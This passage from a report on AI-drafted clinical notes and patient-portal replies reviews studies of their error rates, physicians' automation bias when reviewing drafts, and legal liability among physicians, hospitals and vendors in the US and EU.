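| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | The physician who saw the patient | 32% (serious: 5.3%) |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, from recorded and scripted visits | AI reviewers, with clinicians checking a sample | 31% |

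The UC Davis figures are the most useful for everyday practice because they come from real visits. Omissions were the most common problem, in 18% of notes, followed by hallucinations (statements the model made up) in 11.5%. The physicians were working from memory, so omissions were probably more common than they reported. They thought about one note in 19 contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Examples include a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction, never part of the plan, to start aspirin for ankle pain.

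In the 2026 audit, an AI model searched every note 12 times, looking for a different kind of failure on most passes. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed findings in 177 notes. Many were duplicates, so Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

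A human note-taker would be unlikely to make some of the confirmed errors. One scribe recorded a patient's inaudible name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of those consultations, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, yet the note described the rash as if someone had looked at it.

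None of the AI scribes had access to a patient record, which in a hospital would usually supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. Errors appeared in 21% of notes from one scribe and in 40% and 42% of notes from the other two. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products because the software received the consultations in different ways.

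The rate also depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. When the researchers gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a vendor's low error rate unless the vendor explains how it counted errors.

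Clinicians then checked a sample of the findings without knowing which ones the AI panel had confirmed. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers had also mixed in 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected, and both clinicians upheld all of them. The panel may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with any suspected error they are shown. Fox and colleagues say their design can't separate the two explanations.

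The UC Davis pilot shows how much physicians change drafts, but not how many errors they catch. They typically changed 9% of a draft's words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Many of the untouched notes may have needed no edits, since physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they assessed. The variation between physicians is more worrying. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty and writing style account for some of that difference, but the two probably didn't check with the same care.

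### Physicians given wrong advice on purpose

In the Biro simulation, every physician saw the same faulty drafts. A randomised trial can go further by giving some physicians faulty AI output and others sound output on the same cases. The trials so far have used diagnostic advice, which physicians consider, rather than drafts that they sign.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Assessors who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnostic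 reasoning.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed advice were also less likely to have the right leading diagnosis, by 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

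Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The average therefore also includes people who never looked at its advice.

Older research on other kinds of AI had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Showing clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

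The Qazi trial had no group that worked without AI. It therefore measures how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than with good advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have done alone. Half of the cases in the group given flawed advice had errors, far more than a clinician should meet in practice. That error rate might have made physicians suspicious, in which case the trial would understate the problem.

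### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A physician who sees the draft at the same time as the patient's message may never form an independent opinion to compare it with. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, especially when the AI gave an explanation. Most message software shows the draft straight away. The edited replies in the Boston study look very much like anchoring, since the physicians changed little of the drafts' clinical content.

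Fluent prose makes the problem worse, as Kuhn warned about scribe notes. A confused clinician tends to write a confused note, but a language model's sentences are equally smooth whether or not the facts are right.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, answer questions alone, then view an AI's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions (92%) when they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did.

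The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Questions on which a wrong answer seems well supported may be harder questions, which physicians were less sure about to begin with. Still, although hospitals often assume that linking a draft to its sources makes it easier to check, the links may also make a wrong draft more convincing.

More time would probably help reviewers, but it wouldn't stop them from missing errors altogether. Clinicians would probably cite time pressure first, and a full inbox does leave little time to open each chart. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may be so overextended that they eagerly adopt any technology that promises relief. But wrong advice also misled physicians in the Qazi trial, who had more than 12 minutes per case, compared with the roughly two and a half minutes that clinicians in Groningen spent on a reply.

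The remaining cause is that vigilance falls as errors become rare. A reviewer who has approved 50 good drafts in a row expects the next one to be good and reads it less closely. Biro and colleagues thought this could explain their results, since most of their drafts were sound, which "may have resulted in vigilance decrement". Four of their 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. If attention fades at that error rate, it presumably fades more when one draft in a hundred is dangerous.

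A better model can make care safer even if reviewers become less vigilant, though some people worry that the overall effect could be to make care less safe. Suppose a new model cuts the share of drafts with a dangerous error from 7% to 1%, and reviewers relax so much that they catch a tenth of those drafts rather than a third. Then 0.9% of drafts would go out with a dangerous error, compared with 4.7% before. Even if reviewers caught none of them, the figure would be only 1%.

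Patients are better off in that example, but almost all of their protection now comes from the model. The reviewer removes one dangerous draft in every thousand. If an update makes the software worse, or the hospital starts using it for a kind of patient it handles badly, reviewers who have stopped looking for errors are unlikely to notice. A good model's remaining errors may also be subtler than its earlier ones, which would lower the catch rate further.

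### Whether training or experience solves this

Hospitals usually respond to automation bias with training. The Qazi trial is the best evidence that training isn't enough, because everyone in it had 20 hours of training in how these models work and how to question them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. A similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also suggests that training leaves room for improvement. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw a warning about how reliable each recommendation was.

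Experience helps more, but only up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

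| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among the least experienced readers and 37 among the most experienced. Experienced radiologists have firmer opinions of their own to weigh against the machine's, yet more than half of their readings were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study used images and a single category rather than text, so the exact figures may not apply to drafts.

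Biro's participants were all practising primary care physicians, so they surely knew about diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency that every medical school teaches. The draft led most of them to overlook it, and more lectures on diabetes would not have changed that. Training in reviewing drafts, such as practice with planted errors and immediate feedback, seems more promising than general teaching about AI.

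### Unaided physicians make mistakes too

Physicians also make errors without AI, as defenders of AI drafts point out. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients before clinicians used generative AI to write notes. One in five patients who had read a visit note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those considered it serious. Patients can be wrong about what counts as a mistake, but they also know things about themselves that no auditor can check.

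Clinicians' notes look even worse under a stricter standard. Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two public collections, and averaged 10.7 discrepancies each in one and 7.1 in the other. Good notes leave things out on purpose, so many of these discrepancies would not matter to a working doctor. But anyone who counts every departure from the transcript as a failure in an AI draft should do the same for clinicians' notes.

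Direct comparisons have so far modestly favoured human-written notes. In one evaluation by a scribe vendor, cited in *One note in three*, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports a larger test in the US Veterans Health Administration. Thirty raters scored notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers for five standardised cases, and the human notes scored higher on all five. Both comparisons used AI drafts that no clinician had reviewed. Patients are treated on the basis of reviewed notes, which could be better than both the AI drafts and the human notes.

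AI help seems to improve physicians' answers to diagnostic questions overall, though it sometimes leads them to abandon a correct one. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% after seeing the AI's answer. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. A hospital would need both counts to judge the tool, because the average score hides the 23 new errors. The benefit also varies by task. *AI Consilium* cites one randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which physicians with access scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer.

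The reply is a fair objection to anyone who demands perfect drafts, but it is weaker as a defence of review, because AI drafts can lead many physicians to make the same mistake. Physicians working alone make different mistakes, and the next clinician who sees the patient has a reasonable chance of spotting them. The agreement scores in Boston suggest that when many physicians edit drafts from the same model, their judgements move in the same direction. If the model tends to underrate urgency, they will tend to underrate it too.

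A study would settle the question for portal messages if it compared the harm scores of reviewed drafts and of replies that physicians wrote alone to the same messages. The Biro simulation had no group writing without drafts, so it can't show how many of the 20 physicians would have recognised the child's ketoacidosis from the parent's message alone.

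## Who is liable when an approved draft causes harm

Suppose a real family received one of the faulty replies that most physicians in the Biro simulation failed to correct. A parent writes through the portal one morning that their child is vomiting, constantly thirsty and breathing fast. The AI draft attributes the symptoms to a stomach bug and suggests rest and small sips of water. The physician, who works for the hospital, makes the opening sentence warmer and signs the reply. The parent waits, and by the next evening the child is in intensive care with diabetic ketoacidosis and a swollen brain. The child survives with a permanent disability.

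The family can sue the physician, the hospital and the company that sold the software, and its lawyer would probably name all three. In the United States, state law governs most of these claims and the details vary, but in outline the family has to prove the following:

| Defendant | Legal basis | What the family must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Negligence | The reply fell below the standard of care, and a competent reply would probably have prevented the injury |
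| Hospital, for its staff | Vicarious liability | The physician was negligent while working for the hospital |
| Hospital, for its own conduct | Corporate negligence | The hospital chose, set up or monitored the tool carelessly, and this contributed to the injury |
| Vendor | Product liability | The software counts as a product, its design or warnings were defective, and the defect caused the injury |

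### The claim against the physician

The claim against the physician is the simplest. A physician who answers a patient's message owes that patient a duty of care. To show a breach, the family would call another physician to testify about the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. Here, that clinician would surely have sent the child to hospital at once. The court would compare that with the reply the defendant sent, so nobody would have to explain why the model missed the signs.

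Arguing that AI wrote the words is therefore a poor defence. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes, including AI-generated notes. The same reasoning applies to a signed reply.

The physician can more easily contest causation. A defence expert might testify that the child's brain would have swollen even if the parent had left for the hospital at noon. The portal probably has a notice telling patients not to use it in an emergency, and the defence would ask why the parent didn't phone.

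Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI, which would change what counts as reasonable practice. If software that flags urgent symptoms becomes routine, a physician who works without it could look careless. The change could also help physicians, because courts give weight to what the profession usually does. If most competent physicians skim their drafts, a defence expert could describe skimming as normal, though a jury might still decide that normal practice is too lax.

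Malpractice insurance normally pays the damages, but the payment can still harm the physician's career. Federal law requires insurers to report any malpractice payment they make for a named physician to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals consult before they let a physician practise there. A payment that a hospital makes purely for its own negligence doesn't go on the physician's record, so two settlements of the same size can affect a physician's career very differently.

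### The claims against the hospital

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a family that proves its case against an employed physician has usually proved its case against the hospital too. Many American physicians are independent contractors, and a hospital can argue that it isn't responsible for them. Courts in many states reject that argument if the patient reasonably believed the physician worked for the hospital. A patient can easily make that mistake when a reply arrives in the hospital's portal under the hospital's name.

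A hospital also has duties of its own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital for its own failures in the care of a student who lost a leg after breaking it. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said a hospital must maintain safe equipment and facilities, choose competent physicians, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and enforce adequate rules. Neither case concerned AI, but a drafting tool is arguably equipment, and an instruction to review every draft is a rule that a hospital may fail to enforce.

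The family would need expert evidence about what a careful hospital would have done. Such a hospital might have tested the tool on urgent messages before launch, sent messages with warning signs straight to a nurse, or measured how often its physicians approved faulty drafts. The Biro simulation would help the family because its results have been public since 2025, and a hospital that still relied on physician review alone would struggle to argue that a missed error was unforeseeable.

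The hospital would argue that one simulation with 20 physicians doesn't establish a standard, and that most other hospitals rely on the same kind of review. Both arguments have some merit, because courts haven't settled how closely a hospital must monitor this kind of software. The family must also show that better monitoring would have changed the outcome for this child, which is harder than showing that monitoring was poor.

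Workload could matter a great deal. If the hospital's audit log shows that the physician had 60 messages to clear between appointments, the claim against the hospital becomes stronger. This hardly weakens the claim against the physician, because courts don't generally lower the standard of care for a busy doctor.

### The claim against the vendor

A family suing the vendor first has to persuade the court that the software is a product. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which product liability law doesn't cover. That may be changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after a teenager's suicide. The judge allowed claims about defects in the app's design, but not about the ideas its text expressed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided the claims.

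That distinction is hard to apply to an AI draft. The family objects to what the text told them, which sounds like information. Its lawyers would do better to challenge the design, arguing that the software should have screened each message for signs of an emergency before drafting a reply. In many states they would then have to show that a safer design was practical.

Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says patients may be unable to get information about how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the poor outcome. If a draft omitted a warning, for example, a family can't easily show that a different prompt would have produced it, especially if the vendor has since replaced the model.

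A claim that the vendor failed to warn about the risk looks weaker still. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, courts usually hold that a manufacturer of prescription drugs, and of many medical devices, has done enough if it warned the physician, who then decides what is right for the patient. A vendor that instructs clinicians in its manual to check every draft would invoke this doctrine, and would also argue that the physician's signature, rather than the draft, caused the harm. The argument about causation is less secure, because someone else's later mistake doesn't normally excuse a manufacturer that could have foreseen it.

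The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 decision in case SC-2022-0847 is an encouraging precedent for vendors. The case arose from a death after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer wasn't held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

Vendors of drafting tools can easily write the same term into their licences, and it suits their products because a clinician approves every draft. But the decision binds only Alabama's courts, and it concerned a screening tool, which gives the physician a finding to weigh with other evidence. A drafting tool writes the sentences that the patient reads, so a court elsewhere could reasonably decide that its vendor bears more responsibility for them.

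Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That may be the general trend, but the Alabama ruling reached the opposite conclusion, and it is much closer to the child's case than most AI litigation is.

### How contracts move the bill

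The vendor and the hospital normally agree in advance which of them will pay. Their contract may cap what the vendor owes or include an indemnification clause, in which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses. It usually also has a disclaimer that leaves clinical judgement to the user.

These contract terms can matter more than the verdict in determining who pays. A jury might award the family $3 million and assign half the blame to the vendor. If the contract caps the vendor's liability to the hospital at one year's fees of $200,000, and the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor for claims arising from clinical use, the hospital could end up paying nearly everything. The family isn't a party to the contract and can still sue the vendor, but the hospital would then have to reimburse the vendor.

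Health software companies have long used such clauses. In a 2009 JAMA article, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described these "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for electronic records. Vendors justified them by arguing that clinicians, as trained professionals, should be able to spot and correct the software's errors. Requiring a physician to approve every AI draft makes that argument easier to defend.

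Cohen warns that these arrangements also complicate lawsuits, because each defendant may blame another and existing agreements may already have shifted liability between them. A family with a strong case could wait years while the hospital and vendor argue over a contract the family has never seen. Large hospital systems have the bargaining power to refuse the worst terms, but a three-doctor practice probably has to accept whatever the vendor offers.

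### No public malpractice case so far

In September 2026 Brady reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a practising physician and attorney whom he interviewed, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Most malpractice claims settle, often confidentially, and a case can take years to reach a published decision. Patients may also not know that AI drafted the note or message that misled them, in which case their lawyers would plead ordinary negligence and the complaint would not mention AI.

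AI notes have reached the courts in a privacy case. In late 2025, a patient in San Diego filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, alleging that it had recorded his visit with an ambient scribe without permission. He also alleges that his note contained a false statement that he had consented. He does not allege a medical injury, but the disputed statement was in a note that a clinician was supposed to check.

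Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted by Medical Brief, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve the legal questions. They will decide one case at a time, and early rulings in different states may well conflict. Until the questions are settled, hospitals and insurers have to predict how a jury would react, and experiments with mock jurors help somewhat.

### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

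Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer ran an early experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician either followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in all four, and participants judged the physician's decision.

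When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, physicians gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. Participants apparently considered following the AI somewhat reasonable in itself. That view is more lenient than the traditional legal test, which requires a better justification than a computer's suggestion for departing from standard care.

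Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues tested missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had missed the problem too, and some that the AI had found it. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

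| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| Found it | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged a radiologist much more harshly for overlooking something the AI had found. The radiologist got little protection when the AI missed it too, since the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. In the brain bleed story, participants were much more forgiving when the researchers also told them how often the AI raised false alarms.

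If people judge messages in the same way, the physician in the child's case can expect little sympathy for signing an incorrect draft. A physician who deleted a correct warning from a draft would probably be judged more harshly. This gives clinicians a reason to leave in every warning, even unnecessary ones, which leads to longer replies and more needless trips to the emergency department.

These experiments have limits. Participants read a short scenario alone, while real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. In both studies the AI gave the physician advice, whereas an approved draft goes out under the physician's own name, which might make jurors harsher. Jurors might instead be more forgiving if they learn that the hospital gave the physician the draft and expected a reply within a minute or two.

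### The American Medical Association's proposals

The AMA published a liability framework on 29 October 2026. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that it builds on the association's earlier guidance about how organisations should govern clinical AI.

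In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) reports that the AMA mainly objects to expecting physicians to protect patients from harm caused by clinical AI when much of the technology's development and deployment is beyond physicians' control.

Two weeks later, Bettelheim reports, the AMA took a more forceful position, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Injured patients would bring claims against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, instead of suing the physician for malpractice.

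The new policy places responsibility on hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors when physicians' required use of a specific product leads to a harmful error. The AMA already had a narrower rule, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026). Under that rule, whoever orders the use of an AI system must take on "all applicable liability" if the order prevents others from reducing the risk. Physicians who neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about a tool's safety should not be liable for its performance.

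It's unclear how much of this would help the physician who signed the reply about the child. A hospital may display a draft beside every message, but its physicians usually don't have to use it and can write their own reply, as those in Groningen did. The intended use of a drafting tool also includes reading and correcting the draft, so a vendor would argue that the AMA's proposed protection doesn't cover a physician who signed without a proper check.

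The policies reprinted by Tyroch also bar AI from generating records or messages on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review. The AMA therefore wants physicians to make the final decision but bear less of the liability that normally comes with it. Those aims are compatible if the law separates errors that a competent reviewer could have caught from those that no reviewer could have. In the AMA's example of the second kind, an AI tool makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician can't verify the inputs, whereas the parent's message contained everything the physician needed.

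All of this is lobbying, which does not change the law by itself, and the AMA represents the physicians who would benefit. But because the AMA wants physicians to remain the final reviewers, it has good reason to ask what they can realistically review.

### Hospitals, vendors and insurers

Each of the other parties also prefers that someone else take more of the responsibility. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because many systems are opaque, which makes their flaws hard to identify. That is a fair point about the model itself, but it doesn't cover the hospital's own choices, such as how many messages it gives each physician and whether the draft appears before the physician has read the patient's message.

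Vendors state their position on liability most clearly in their licences. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has focused on regulation. It wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Many drafting tools fall outside the agency's authority anyway because they do not meet the legal definition of a medical device.

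Liability insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional terms that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. These terms don't apply to physicians' malpractice policies, which normally cover negligent care whatever tool the physician used. They matter more to a vendor or hospital that assumes its general policy would pay for a faulty product. An AI company without cover may be unable to pay a large award, which would leave the patient's family relying on the physician's and hospital's insurance. The AMA's demand for compulsory insurance is therefore sensible.

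### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the physicians' complaint its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and a crew used to automated flight suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

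The vendor chooses the model, the hospital decides which parts of the chart the model receives, and both benefit from a fast turnaround. The physician reviewing the draft joins at the last step, when a fluent reply is already on the screen, but if that reply is wrong, the physician's name is the only one on it.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Nicholson Price (2025), a law professor at the University of Michigan, points out that regulators and hospitals leave much of the work of making AI safe to individual clinicians, and that research shows clinicians are poorly prepared for it. He argues that holding physicians ultimately responsible for the outcome doesn't fit how medicine and its technology now work. He wants policymakers to set standards that account for differences among human reviewers and their situations.

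According to Pakenham-Walsh's (2026) summary of *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint published in The Lancet in June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues propose moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy medical AI tools, among other reforms. They argue that human oversight of medical AI offers more symbolic reassurance than protection, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory approval. They add that a neutral single reviewer will miss harms that fall on particular groups of patients, and that constant human review is unrealistic in countries where each clinician has an enormous patient load.

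Physicians plausibly have more reason to open the chart if they are liable for errors they miss, but research on malpractice law gives only modest support to this argument for keeping them liable. In a 2020 JAMA review, Mello and colleagues found that most of 37 studies showed no link between greater liability risk and better care. The threat of a lawsuit seems even less likely to help when the reviewer doesn't notice the error, as was presumably the case for the physicians who signed the reply about ketoacidosis in the simulation.

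Physician liability also gives the patient a clear defendant. The family knows who signed the reply, can prove negligence without access to the vendor's software, and can normally rely on the physician's insurance. A law that protected the physician without making it easier to sue other defendants would leave the family worse off. This is probably the best reason to resist the AMA's proposals as they stand, because patients would have to pursue defendants against whom Cohen expects them to struggle.

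However, a hospital would be just as clear a defendant if the law held it liable for every harmful reply sent through its portal. It has more money than a physician and controls both the physician's workload and the software. Legal scholars call this approach enterprise liability and proposed it for medical injuries long before generative AI. This approach would also put the cost of missed errors on the organisation that decides how long physicians have to review each draft.

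The effect on professional trust is harder to assess. Patients confide in a physician partly because that person has promised to look after them, and a signature that carried no responsibility would give them little assurance. Medical Economics quotes a speaker at an AMA panel who told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". But physicians can have this professional duty without bearing all the legal liability. Even if the hospital paid the damages, a medical board could still discipline a physician who signed drafts without reading them.

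The most defensible arrangement is probably to make the hospital primarily liable to the patient, with a right to recover from the vendor for defects. Physicians would remain answerable for careless review if they had the information and time to do it properly. In the child's case, the physician would still bear some of the blame, because the warning signs were in the message and recognising them didn't depend on anything hidden in the software.

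### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union will soon make claims against vendors considerably easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update can bring older software under the new ones.

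The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. A European family in the same position would have to prove that the drafting tool was defective and that the defect caused the child's injury, but not that the vendor was careless. If the family presents a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the family has shown to be likely.

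Two other provisions limit how far physician review protects a vendor. A vendor can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so a licence like the one in Alabama wouldn't defeat the claim by itself. The vendor also owes the family no less if someone else's mistake, such as the physician's failure to catch the error, contributed to the injury. The vendor would then have to seek a contribution from the hospital or physician under national law.

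The vendor could still argue that the tool wasn't defective because it was designed for use with a competent reviewer. A court would have to decide what safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account how clinicians can reasonably be expected to use the tool. Evidence that reviewers often miss dangerous errors would count against a design that relies on reviewers to catch them.

The old distinction between products and information could also complicate liability. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The court held that inaccurate health advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive likewise excludes information from its definition of a product. A vendor might argue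 that a bad draft is only information. The family would reply that the software's purpose is to produce such text. That seems the better argument, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new rules.

The directive doesn't cover medical services, so claims against physicians and hospitals for careless treatment still fall under each country's own law. But a hospital that builds its own drafting tool may count as a manufacturer and face claims under the directive as well. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

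## Laws and regulations that depend on human review

Courts examine a physician's review after an error has harmed a patient, but some regulations give review a legal effect much earlier. A clinician's check can exempt a hospital from telling patients about the AI, or help keep a vendor's software out of medical device regulation. The rules differ considerably in how much checking they require.

### California's notice to patients

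The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since 1 January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. Each communication must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone call. JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* points out that messages about scheduling or billing don't need the notice.

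These requirements don't apply to a message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The act doesn't define reading or reviewing. It doesn't set a minimum review time, require the reviewer to open the chart, or require the clinic to keep a record of the review. The reviewer can be a nurse or pharmacist instead of a physician. California doesn't license medical assistants, so a clinic that leaves the review to them probably still has to include the notice.

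The exemption was added fairly late. The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, listed the exemption among recent amendments in an analysis dated nine days before the Assembly's final debate.

The act sets no specific penalties, according to Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024). Physicians who break it answer to the state's medical boards, and clinics and hospitals are subject to the usual enforcement under their licensing laws. Violations will be hard to find because a patient who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that AI wrote the message, or to complain.

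Under AB 3030, a hospital can send an unreviewed AI message with a notice, or pay a clinician to read the message and send it without the notice. Managers who worry that the notice will unsettle patients have a reason to pay for the reading, which is a good result. But the law gives them no reason to pay for more than the quickest reading that counts. The hospital gets the same exemption whether the clinician reads the draft for half a minute or also spends two minutes in the chart.

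Assuming the physicians in the Biro simulation read the faulty drafts they approved, none of those replies would have needed a notice in California.

### Whether to tell patients anyway

A hospital can tell patients that AI helped draft a message even when the law doesn't require it. According to a 2024 New York Times report, UC San Diego Health has done so with a line saying that software generated part of the message and a clinician reviewed and edited it.

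Most patients seem to want to know when AI is involved; MedTech Dive reports a patient advocate's figure of about 91%. Disclosure may also make care safer, because the patient is the last person who can catch an error and often knows things that the reviewer doesn't. A parent who knows that software drafted the reply about a vomiting child might be quicker to phone the clinic when the advice doesn't seem to fit.

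The usual objection to putting a notice on every message is that clinicians adopt the words they approve, just as physicians have long signed letters that a nurse or secretary drafted. Patients might also stop reading the notices, or doubt sound advice because of them. If hospitals came to treat the notice as a warning that excuses mistakes, patients would be worse off.

For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 members of the Duke health system's patient advisory group about sample replies. Respondents slightly preferred the replies AI had written, but their satisfaction was roughly a tenth of a point lower on a five-point scale when they were told that AI was the author. More than three-quarters were satisfied whatever they were told about authorship.

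A notice therefore seems to lower satisfaction only slightly, at least among people engaged enough to join such a group. Satisfaction scores don't measure whether a notice helps patients catch mistakes. The argument that the clinician has adopted the words depends on how well the clinician checked them, and since many checks are poor, telling patients seems the better default.

### The American test for decision-support software

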